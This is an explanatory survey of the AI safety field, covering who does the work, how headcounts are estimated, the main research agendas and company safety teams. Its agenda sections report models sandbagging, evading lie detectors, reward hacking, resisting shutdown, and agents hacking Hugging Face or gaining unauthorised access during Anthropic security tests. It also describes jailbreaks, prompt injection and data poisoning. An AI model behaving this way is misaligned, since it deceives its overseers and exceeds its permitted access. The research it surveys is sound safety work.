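# The AI safety field: its organisations, research agendas and ways in

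## What counts as AI safety work, and how many people do it

AI safety is research, policy and supporting work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Such harm could come from a system that acts against its developers' intentions and that nobody can stop, or from people who use a capable model to build a weapon or attack a computer network. The field has two main branches. Researchers in technical AI safety examine what happens inside a model, train it to behave differently, test what it can do, or build safeguards around it. People in AI governance work on laws, public institutions, company policies and international agreements. Both branches rely on supporting staff, such as operations people who handle finances and hiring, and field-builders who run courses and fellowships (fixed-term programmes, usually paid, in which a participant does a project under a mentor).

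Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety, and any count of the people working on it depends on the definition used. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) introduces the name "Catastrophic Conception" for definitions that limit the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harms from future systems. This usage is common. In November 2026, the Mother Jones article *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* described the term "AI safety" as "near-monopolized" by a small circle of nonprofits that mostly fear existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research output, defines AI safety much more broadly, as research on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects. A paper on keeping a crop-disease classifier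 accurate in poor light would count under this definition but not under the catastrophic one.

AI ethics is a neighbouring field that deals with fairness, accountability, transparency and the immediate social effects of algorithms. Like AI safety, it tries to protect people from AI, but its researchers and institutions are mostly different. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed a network of over 6,000 papers and described the two fields as working in parallel with little exchange.

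### The kinds of body that do the work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, has the most detailed public list of who does this work. It estimates each organisation's staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount split among several people. The numbers in the table below come from that list.

| Kind of body | What its people do | Examples, with estimated FTEs in 2025 |
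|---|---|---|
| Company teams | Study and safeguard the models their employer trains; some work on policy | Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30 technical, 10 governance), OpenAI (15 technical, 10 governance) |
| Nonprofits | Research, model testing, policy work, campaigning | Centre for the Governance of AI (40), METR (31), Redwood Research (10) |
| University groups | Academic research and the training of doctoral students | Stanford Center for AI Safety (20), Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (10) |
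| Government institutes | Test models, advise ministers, write or apply rules | UK AI Security Institute (50 technical, 25 non-technical), European AI Office (50) |
| Funders | Choose and pay for projects | Coefficient Giving, under its former name Open Philanthropy (15) |
| Training programmes | Prepare newcomers for research or policy jobs | MATS (20) |

Some organisations fit two rows. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to join the field, counts the UK institute as a grantmaker and notes that many research organisations also run long fellowships or visitor programmes. Startups are harder to place. Goodfire, a company that builds tools for looking inside models, has 29 FTEs on the list, nearly as many as METR.

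### How the field grew

Before 2015 the field consisted of a few institutes, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (founded in 2000), Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2005), Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2012) and the Future of Life Institute (2014). According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI in 2018, when OpenAI introduced its first GPT language model, and by 2025 there were six times as many. Of the 69 technical organisations in the LessWrong list, 53 were founded in 2021 or later.

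In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours attributes part of the growth to the surge of interest that followed advanced language models, and much of the rest to deliberate recruitment. Its evidence is a survey of several hundred people in the field, run by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. Over 60% cited a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in how they chose their path. The survey included only people who had already joined the field, so it cannot show how many would have joined anyway. 80,000 Hours also does field-building itself.

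### Counting people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates how many people work at each organisation its search found, using the organisation's team page, staff on LinkedIn and published work. It also records when each organisation started. It describes each final headcount as "an intuitive guess based on this information". For the large AI companies, it aims to include only teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models.

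The 2022 version of this estimate was about 400 FTEs, with 300 in technical work and 100 in non-technical work. The 2025 version is about 1,100, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical. The technical rows sum to 629 FTEs, or 604 without three organisations marked as closed in 2024, which is consistent with the stated total. The text gives 500 non-technical FTEs at 49 organisations, but the published table has 489 at 45. This discrepancy is small compared with the guesswork in the individual rows.

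The author's growth rates don match those implied by the two headline estimates. The author fitted an exponential curve to the technical data and got growth of 24% a year for organisations and 21% for FTEs. A straight line fitted the non-technical data well, and the author gives a rate of roughly 30% a year for both organisations and staff, although a straight line has no constant percentage rate. The headline technical estimate rose from 300 to 600 in three years, or about 26% a year, and the non-technical estimate rose from 100 to 500, or about 71% a year.

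Much of that second gap probably comes from a longer list of organisations. Non-technical organisations that already existed in 2022, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, account for about 290 of the 489 FTEs in the 2025 table, so the old figure of 100 either left out many of these people or predates much of the hiring. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the estimates for earlier years, apparently because previous counts had missed people, and suggested that the true current figure might be 50 to 100% higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. The author agreed that a longer list was one reason for the revisions.

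The other reason was that the 2025 model assumes each organisation has always had as many staff as it has now, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. It estimates about 50 FTEs for the whole technical field in 2015. A commenter who was around at the time guessed 30 at most, and the author accepted that 50 was too high. Overestimating the early years flattens the fitted curve, so the number of technical staff probably grew faster than 21% a year.

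Safety staff at companies are the hardest to count from outside. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg Opinion piece published in Mint in March 2026, reports that the large developers gave no numbers when asked. Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, then searched LinkedIn profiles, company sites and news reports for the column. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Its count for Anthropic was 119, about three times the 40 on the LessWrong list.

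The months between the two counts explain some of that difference, and the definitions probably explain more. Glass.ai used a broad definition that included people working on security or on protecting users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts and even bug bounty participants. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the result too low but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic argued that safety runs through all its key teams and is "not siloed into one function". That may well be true, but it also makes the claim impossible for outsiders to check.

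### The academics a list of organisations misses

A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI raised a more basic objection to the LessWrong estimate. He argued that it counts people at AI safety organisations, and so misses many academics who work almost entirely on safety but belong to no such organisation and never use the label. He also estimated that his own centre had about 18 technical FTEs, compared with the 10 listed. The author conceded the main point and gave an example of someone the estimate would miss, a person who considers herself a language-model researcher and divides her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods (ways of getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend).

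University groups account for only about 130 of the 604 technical FTEs on the LessWrong list. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* ranks Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the three largest producers of AI safety articles, and Tsinghua University fifth. The LessWrong list has no entry for Carnegie Mellon or Tsinghua. The Observatory's broad definition includes much work that has little to do with severe harm, so its ranking can't be used to estimate how many people the list misses, but omitting two such large producers is a significant gap.

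The same difficulty arises when scholars use organisations to find papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) drew part of its sample of safety papers from about twenty organisations. The list includes all of Google Research and Meta, where most staff work on other things, but only a few university groups. The paper filled some of the gap with work from a safety workshop and from individual researchers identified in an earlier survey.

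### Counting papers

One can also classify the research directly, without starting from organisations. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven cover machine learning or language processing, and three cover ethics and society. A language model put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety, AI ethics, the reliability of narrower systems, or general machine learning. This first pass kept doubtful cases as safety candidates, which gave 3,172 papers. In a second pass, the model rated how central safety was to each candidate and dropped those where it was peripheral, leaving 2,182.

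The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% over the same period, so the growth of the conferences explains only part of the increase. In 2025, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers (1,213) for the first time.

To test the labels, Silva and Oduro ran a second model from a different family on samples. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics. They agreed 85% of the time on how central the concern was, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. One of the authors reviewed the 34 disagreements on that question and sided with the original model in 29. The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but the trend is much more reliable because the first-pass numbers follow the same pattern.

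The number of papers rose 38-fold in five years, while the headcount, growing at 21% a year, would rise only about 2.6-fold. Most of the new authors probably work outside the listed organisations, though the study's classification exaggerates their number. It counts research on fooling an image classifier as reliability, while the same kind of research on a large language model counts as safety. An academic who moved from images to language models around 2023 therefore became a safety researcher in the data without changing her interests much.

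Conference papers also leave out much of what the dedicated organisations do. The LessWrong list puts METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute's technical staff under "evals", the testing of models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, with 100 FTEs in total. Silva and Oduro found 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations in six years of conferences. They found 21 on policy and governance, the main work of many of the 500 non-technical FTEs. Their study covers only main conference tracks, not workshops, journals, preprints or industry reports. Adding the two counts would not help, because they overlap by an unknown amount.

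Silva and Oduro made their count to criticise the field. They adopted the narrow definition that AI companies use in their own safety frameworks and asked whose injuries it covers. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, against 78% of the ethics papers. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. They concede that their rules produce some of this pattern, because papers on social bias in language models are classed as ethics by default. The 11% is also low because a paper that mentions only catastrophic risk does not count as mentioning harm to people. Another of their measures, which does not depend on the classes, shows a similar pattern. Of 254 papers about race, three describe the harm in the vocabulary of safety. Considerably more people therefore work on preventing harm from AI than are counted as working in "AI safety".

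### What turned up when someone tried to list everyone

In spring 2026 MATS, whose fellowship pairs newcomers with research mentors, paid a contractor to find every organisation in the field and estimate its headcount and annual spending, almost entirely from public information. The contractor expected MATS to publish a formal report later that year, and posted some personal observations first as *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026). The notes are informal and MATS has not endorsed them, but they show in detail where a count goes wrong.

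Adding up team pages counts some people more than once. The contractor found the same man in a senior position at four organisations, Lucid Computing, Seldon Labs, Andon Labs and Workshop Labs, and others also held roles at several organisations. The man had funded many safety organisations, and funders often take advisory or leadership roles in the groups they back. Contractors, on the other hand, are left out, and the contractor notes that he appears in no organisation's headcount.

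Other organisations work only partly on AI. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative manages research expenses for 26 groups, pays living stipends to some researchers and helps Coefficient Giving administer grants, but many of its projects concern other existential risks. Non-Trivial, which gives young researchers mentoring and scholarships of up to $10,000, also covers biosecurity, climate and global health; an estimated 10 to 25% of its money and effort goes to AI. A fifth of its staff could be counted as working on AI safety, though the contractor finds it odd to say that the field contains 20% of a scholarship programme. The same problem arises with Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The LessWrong list puts it at 25 FTEs, but a member of the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks from transformative AI.

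The contractor found many websites that consist of a statement about the importance of the problem, a call to action and contact details, with no sign of activity since, but later heard that one that looked abandoned may belong to a group that works quietly. The Alliance for Secure AI Action at first looked like a fancier version of the same thing, but turned out to have a staff of nine and a six-figure advertising campaign. Safe Superintelligence, the company of the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $3 billion and employed an estimated 50 people. Its whole public output seemed to be a 217-word manifesto and a link for applicants, so nobody outside can tell how many of the 50 to count as doing safety work.

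Even an active organisation can have no staff. The LessWrong table lists 10 FTEs for the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network through which Chinese institutes speak abroad and advise their government. The contractor found that it had almost no budget and no staff, since its people work at the member institutes.

The 1,100 FTEs are therefore best read as a rough, probably low count of people at organisations that someone recognised as part of the field in 2025. Sulzhenko's *What do I mean by AI Safety?* quotes a higher estimate from 80,000 Hours, that a few thousand people focus their work on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work). For comparison, 80,000 Hours notes that one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

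## What the field studies, and who studies it

Which topics and researchers count as part of AI safety depends on how the field is defined. The most detailed map of technical work is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series. It covers work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended effects. It excludes the deliberate misuse of models, as well as policy, strategy, society's resilience to AI, tests of general ability, and products such as standards and secure data centres.

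Arb's review sorts the work into about 70 research agendas. Its *Methodology* page describes an agenda as an abstraction that spans several papers and organisations, which may be linked by similar methods, similar aims or ties between the people involved. Anthropic's research on circuits, the small working parts inside a model, is a coherent agenda with known leaders. "Iterative alignment", the everyday adjustment of models at nearly every AI company, has no leader, and many of its contributors would not think of it as an agenda.

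The 2025 review mainly divides the field into black-box work, which deals with a model's behaviour, and white-box work, which looks inside the model. The 2024 edition divided it into control and understanding. Evaluations and research on multiple AI systems have their own sections, and a paper can appear under several agendas. For most agendas, Arb gives a theory of change (the steps by which the work should reduce risk), some critiques, names, funders and a rough staff estimate.

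The team spent about two hours on each entry and says it has no special expertise in most of them. It used language models to filter more than 3,000 links, then checked the results by hand and kept about 800. Some errors survived, such as a paper credited to Nevan Wichers and colleagues in one entry and to Said Boulite and colleagues in another. The review is therefore more reliable on what work exists than on who did it. Arb concedes that it also favours work that already fits into a paper or blog post.

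Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, map what researchers ought to study. They wrote it with a third lead writer, Oskar Galeev, after a meeting in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and the Shanghai AI Lab. It has four parts:

- assessing risks;
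- building trustworthy systems;
- controlling systems after release;
- making society more resilient to failures and misuse.

Resilience became a separate part in 2026 because more and more incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The most urgent priorities include preventing misuse for cyberattacks, biological weapons and sexual abuse imagery. Most of this misuse falls outside Arb's scope. The other urgent priorities are the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and better ways to test and oversee models that resist both. The document records points of broad agreement, so it is less useful for finding unpopular ideas that might prove important.

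Both maps leave out policy research, so the table below includes it alongside nine technical agendas. The last column lists backgrounds that suit the work but are not required.

| Agenda | Central question | Organisations | Useful backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to behave well | How can developers shape what a model tends to do? | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | Machine learning, data work, philosophy |
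| Interpretability | What happens inside a model when it produces an answer? | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, university groups | Machine learning, mathematics, physics, neuroscience |
| Scalable oversight | How can people check work they could not do themselves? | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, UK AI Security Institute | Machine learning, theoretical computer science, psychology |
| Evaluations | What could a model do, and what does it tend to do? | METR, Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute, company teams | Software engineering, statistics, cybersecurity, biology |
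| Deliberately misaligned models | How does misalignment arise, and would anyone notice? | Truthful AI, Anthropic, OpenAI | Machine learning, experimental design |
| Robustness and security | Can a model withstand people who attack or alter it? | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, FAR.AI | Security, privacy, machine learning |
| Safe-by-design systems | Can developers build in a safety property from the start? | LawZero, Center for Human-Compatible AI | Formal verification, programming languages, control theory |
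| Theory of agents | What are an AI system's goals and beliefs? | Google DeepMind, university groups | Logic, probability, game theory |
| Many AI systems | What happens when AI systems deal with one another? | Cooperative AI Foundation, Carnegie Mellon | Game theory, economics, distributed systems |
| Governance | Which rules would help, and how could anyone check compliance? | Centre for the Governance of AI, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Future of Life Institute | Law, political science, economics, hardware engineering |

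### Training models to behave well

A language model first learns to continue text. At that stage it does not reliably follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests, so developers train it further. People or other models rate its answers, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. Some companies also write down the values and rules they want, in a document called a constitution or model specification, and train the model to follow it.

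Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents do this kind of work "in some sense". That is nearly as many as the LessWrong count found in the whole technical field, and that count mostly excluded such people. Counting ordinary product training as safety work could therefore nearly double the number of technical staff.

A model that learns one mild form of misbehaviour in training, such as cheating on a coding test, can become more inclined to misbehave in general. A recent method called inoculation prompting addresses this by instructing the model to misbehave during training. Wichers and colleagues found in 2025 that this improved the model's behaviour in later tests. A plausible explanation is that the model learns to connect the cheating with the instruction, which is absent after training.

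The worry about the whole agenda is that training acts on outputs, so a model that has learned to please its raters can look just like one that shares their aims. Arb's account of why the agenda should work is mostly a list of assumptions, including that a model will find deception hard on its first attempt and that training for good behaviour also removes bad behaviour. An experiment by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, which Arb also lists, shows why the second assumption matters. They found that training models with a lie detector could lead them either to be honest or to evade the detector.

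Supporters answer that a written specification gives researchers a standard to test against, so they can look for departures from it, retrain the model and reduce the risk step by step. This only works for failures that the tests reveal.

### Interpretability

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a lay history of mechanistic interpretability, the main branch of interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the model. Researchers first looked for single neurons that stood for single concepts, such as cats, and found that models do not work that way. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", while neurons 1 and 3 might mean "chair". The researchers trained a second, smaller AI to find these combinations, which they call features, and one early success came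 from a model with only 512 neurons.

The results on real language models were disappointing. Teams that mapped the same model got different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" also responded to vaguely awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to unrelated text. When researchers used features for practical jobs such as lie detection, simpler methods such as linear probes usually did at least as well. To make a linear probe, researchers average a model's internal activity over many examples of a concept, then look for the resulting direction in new activity.

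As a result, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help advanced AI go well, with empirical checks on progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six co-authors, explains the change. Other researchers have continued with ambitious reverse-engineering. Arb estimates that 100 to 200 people work on reverse-engineering and 50 to 100 on features, though the two groups probably overlap.

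A 2025 result from Julian Minder and colleagues fits the pragmatic approach. They compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, which is extra training on a small set of examples. Narrow fine-tuning left clearly readable traces in the difference. An auditor could use such traces to learn what someone had trained a model to do, though broad training may leave less obvious ones.

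Critics doubt that interpretability will ever reliably expose a deceptive model, since nobody can be sure of having understood everything relevant. The pragmatic answer is to stop demanding complete understanding and judge a method by whether it beats simpler alternatives on a task that matters. This standard is sensible, but adopting it means giving up the hope of confirming that a model has no hidden aims, which was much of the original programme's appeal.

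### Supervising systems more capable than their supervisors

If a model writes a proof or a large program that its supervisors cannot follow, their ratings stop being useful. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. The problem is already practical. Casper and Mindermann report that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and that the developers' staff may struggle to understand and verify the arrangement.

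In one method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. The idea is that a judge who could not find the answer alone may still recognise a flaw when an opponent points it out. Salman Rahman and colleagues found in 2025 that AI debate helped judges assess controversial claims.

A dishonest debater might still win by making an argument so tangled that the honest side cannot find the error. To address this, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving designed a form of debate in 2025 in which one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. Under certain mathematical conditions, the honest side can win without far more computation than its opponent. It is not yet known whether real debates meet those conditions.

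Supervisors can also read the text that a model writes while it works through a problem, its "chain of thought". According to *Math for AI safety*, investigators of the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face relied on this text to learn how a group of AI agents had reasoned about the hack. Yanda Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that reasoning models do not always write what they think. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued that this matters less on hard tasks, because a model that needs to reason in writing struggles to hide its reasoning from a monitor. Newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, so that argument may not hold for long.

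Researchers in AI control, a related agenda, study how a developer could get useful work from a model it does not trust while preventing serious harm.

### Testing for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour

Evaluators run dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. They run alignment evaluations to see how it tends to behave, such as whether it lies or works against its instructions. Their methods range from fixed sets of tasks to "uplift studies", which measure how much a model increases what a would-be attacker could do. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time the task takes a human.

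Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model. Casper and Mindermann report that several developers' evaluations no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, and that models outperform PhD-level experts on some biological and chemical benchmarks. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the findings of a pilot in which each ran alignment evaluations on the other's models.

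A good benchmark score is weak evidence about performance in ordinary use, as Casper and Mindermann stress, and agents are often less reliable on real tasks than their scores suggest. Some models can now also tell when they are being tested, which is a harder problem. Such a model might behave well only during the test, or it might hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

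Evaluators can partly address sandbagging by looking inside the model as well as at its answers. Joseph Bloom and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute have tried to detect it from the model's internal activity. To test such a detector, researchers need a model they know is sandbagging, so they have to make one.

### Building misaligned models on purpose

AI safety researchers use the term "model organism" for a model they have deliberately trained to have a flaw, so that they can study how the flaw develops and check whether their tests and repairs work. The term comes from biology, where it refers to species such as fruit flies and mice, which biologists study because they can control them.

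The best-known recent finding is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on one narrow bad task can make it misbehave broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025. According to Arb Research, the effects include deception, resistance to shutdown, harmful advice and extremist sympathies, none of which the training rewarded directly. Mia Taylor and colleagues then found misaligned behaviour in models that had only learned to cheat on harmless tasks. At OpenAI, Miles Wang and colleagues found features inside a model that correspond to different personas and control the effect. Arb estimates that 10 to 50 people work on emergent misalignment.

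This research could mislead if a flaw that researchers put into a model differs from one that arises by accident. Some critics think emergent misalignment partly reflects models' sensitivity to the wording of a prompt. One way to answer them is to make the training more realistic. In 2025, a researcher writing as Jozdien trained on more realistic examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. The resulting misalignment differed from that in earlier experiments and was deeper. This counts against the whole effect being an artefact, but it also confirms that the simplest model organisms can be poor guides to more realistic ones.

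### Robustness and security

A well-behaved model is of limited use if an attacker can easily change its behaviour. The attacker might phrase a request so that the model ignores its training (a jailbreak), hide instructions in a web page that an agent will read (a prompt injection), or plant harmful examples in the training data. The developer of an open-weight model also has to expect that people will retrain it.

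A common defence is a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs and outputs. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues described Anthropic's version, Constitutional Classifiers, in a 2025 paper and tested it against thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak. Arb estimates that more than 100 people work on safeguards of this general kind, mostly at the large companies. Alexandra Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that the number of poisoned training samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow, so a larger training set does not dilute the attack.

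The record so far gives grounds for pessimism. Casper and Mindermann write that users can consistently get around the safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical abilities. Open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, and their safeguards are fairly easy to remove.

For open-weight models, the most promising response is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that this makes a model harder to tamper with, and Casper and Mindermann consider it the safeguard currently hardest to remove. They do not expect prevention to be enough, and also recommend faster repair of software vulnerabilities and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

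### Safe-by-design systems and formal guarantees

Most of the methods described so far test or improve a model that nobody fully understands. Other researchers want to build systems in which a safety property follows from the design. They write a specification of what the system should do, then try to verify that the system meets it, ideally with a mathematical proof.

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues applied this idea to prompt injections in 2025. They used the software around the model to limit what untrusted text can cause the system to do, rather than training a model to recognise malicious instructions. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes the more radical approach of developing AI that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. Casper and Mindermann list such non-agentic systems as possible guardrails for agents.

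Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and elsewhere study assistance games, in which an AI assistant starts out unsure what a person wants and has to learn it. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues published a method for solving these games at larger scale.

A guarantee covers only what is written in the specification. *Math for AI safety* illustrates this with an imaginary tool for proving inequalities, which produces a formally correct proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician had in mind. "Do not harm people" is harder to specify than an inequality, so the gap between the specification and the intention will usually be wider for a general-purpose assistant. However, some useful properties are much narrower than good behaviour in general. For example, a defence against prompt injection needs rules about what untrusted text may trigger, and engineers can write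 those.

### The mathematical theory of agents

Specifying that an AI agent has acceptable goals requires knowing what its goals are. Its beliefs matter too. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of a pizza delivery drone that becomes dangerous if its map marks a highway as the delivery address. Researchers in this agenda look for definitions of goals and beliefs that are precise enough to measure, and for theorems about how agents with given properties will act. The Causal Incentives Working Group at Google DeepMind is one of the groups doing related work.

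One line of research starts with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. The situation changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then it would reject a program that behaved identically but was formatted differently. A better program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

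Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each is waiting to prove something about the other. Barász, Christiano and colleagues showed that they do cooperate. The proof uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let PA be Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for reasoning about numbers, and write □P for "P has a proof in PA". The theorem is:

If PA proves (□P → P), then PA proves P.

Let P be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of P exists, each FairBot will eventually find it and cooperate, which makes P true. PA can verify this, so PA proves (□P → P). By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, and both programs cooperate. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as PA proves only true facts about what the programs do. Duclaux and colleagues have recently checked cooperation of this kind by computer and built a pipeline that automatically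 writes the proofs for pairs of programs.

The obvious objection is that real AI systems do not search through proofs of unlimited length. Andrew Critch has partly answered it with a version of FairBot that considers only proofs up to length k. Two copies cooperate once k is large enough, but how large k must be for a specific formal system is an open problem. An agent might also need to act before it has any proof. Work on logical induction shows how it could assign something like probabilities to unproved statements. These are treated like share prices and set so that no reasonably fast trader with limited risk could make unlimited profit from them.

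The harder part of the objection is that a modern AI system is a vast neural network, and another program can learn very little about what it will do by reading its code. *Math for AI safety* presents the FairBot theorem as a proof of concept, which seems right.

### Interactions among many AI systems

Research on multi-agent safety deals with problems that only appear when several AI systems interact. For example, the transparency that lets programs cooperate could also let them collude against the people they work for. Methods include game theory, simulations and experiments in which language models negotiate or compete. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds some of the work. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon study how the owners of AI agents could change the agents' options so that no owner ends up worse off.

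Batu El and James Zou found in 2025 that language models became misaligned when they competed for audiences. Because the pressure came from the competition, testing each model alone beforehand might not have revealed the problem.

The Hugging Face attack weakens the objection that such experiments are too artificial and that making each system safe is a more direct approach. *Math for AI safety* recounts that hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking the site after another AI agent, not a human, supplied it. Training the individual agents better might have prevented this, but evaluators would have had to test how the agents respond to one another. Casper and Mindermann judge practices for multi-agent systems to be less mature than those for single agents.

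### Governance research and compute verification

Governance researchers use the methods of law, economics and political science, and some also need technical knowledge. Casper and Mindermann exclude AI policy research from their document but make a good case for it. They think existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but developers lacked the incentives and accountability to adopt them, which more technical research alone would not fix.

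Compute verification is the area of governance research closest to engineering. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which are physical objects that can be counted and inspected. Researchers hope to build mechanisms into the hardware that would let a company or state prove it was keeping a commitment, such as a limit on training, without revealing commercial secrets. Proposals to ban superintelligence, one of which is before the UK House of Commons, make this work more pressing, because an international ban would need some form of verification.

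The most encouraging recent development is political. Casper and Mindermann list certain verification mechanisms among the areas where rival companies and countries could cooperate without giving up much, and contributors from both American and Chinese developers helped write the document. But they contributed as individuals, and the document does not bind their employers.

Verification could be useful without catching every violation. A determined state might hide chips or tamper with the hardware, but a frontier training run is much harder to hide than a few servers. No such verification system exists yet, and Casper and Mindermann list the hardware mechanisms as a subject for research.

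### Where newcomers learn the work

*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, which Garg published on 2 December 2026, uses fellowship projects to examine which agendas new people are training in, something a map of existing research does not show. Garg had read many project descriptions while applying for research jobs, mostly without success in AI safety. Garg treats each project as a mentor's bet on what is worth studying. Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each with research themes. The first theme in the findings is mechanistic interpretability.

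Lists of this kind are better evidence of what mentors want to supervise than of what newcomers end up learning, because one mentor may take several fellows and another none, and large programmes train more people than small ones.

The sample also leaves out the fellowships that AI companies run, which have different priorities. OpenAI's fellowship prioritises evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy, the oversight of agents and severe misuse, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). Interpretability is not on that list, but Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* includes it among Anthropic's safety topics, along with scalable oversight, adversarial robustness and AI welfare. Anthropic has separate tracks for security, reinforcement learning, machine learning systems, and economics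 and policy.

Neither company's list includes the mathematical theory of agents. A mathematician can start working on it without a fellowship. *Math for AI safety* comes with a public collection of open problems, and the problems in the survey itself require no previous experience in the field.

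## Safety teams inside AI companies, with Anthropic as the case

The companies that train the most capable AI models employ safety staff, who can study a model during training and change how the company trains it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes the most about this work. For the year to November 2025, Arb Research lists 21 safety outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI, six from Meta and none from xAI.

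### What Anthropic's safety staff do

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* names four areas of work: security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Security staff protect the models from theft and sabotage. Alignment researchers study how a model could come to cause harm without anyone asking it to, and how to train or test against that. One project on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* compared teams of AI agents with single agents and found that the teams' solutions were more effective but less aligned.

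Interpretability researchers also help when something goes wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), investigators are using interpretability methods, among others, to find out whether the models realised the systems were real.

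Other staff test each model before release, but these tests can miss serious faults. Anthropic conceded in September 2026 that its pre-release audit had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Staff have since added a hacking exercise that the model can solve only by going outside the permitted scope, to see whether it stops.

Safeguards staff build and run the software around a model, mainly classifiers that block requests for things like malware. Government institutes in the US and UK test these defences, and Anthropic says this testing has led to improvements.

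Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the release of its models to their risk. The company published the first version in September 2023, according to its *Transparency Hub*. In such a policy, a company sets out how it will test its models for severe risks and which security measures and safeguards it will apply. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published one, including Meta and xAI.

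The weakness of these policies is that each company writes its own and can revise it. A report by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments while their models grew more powerful (reported in Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

### From a training fault to released models

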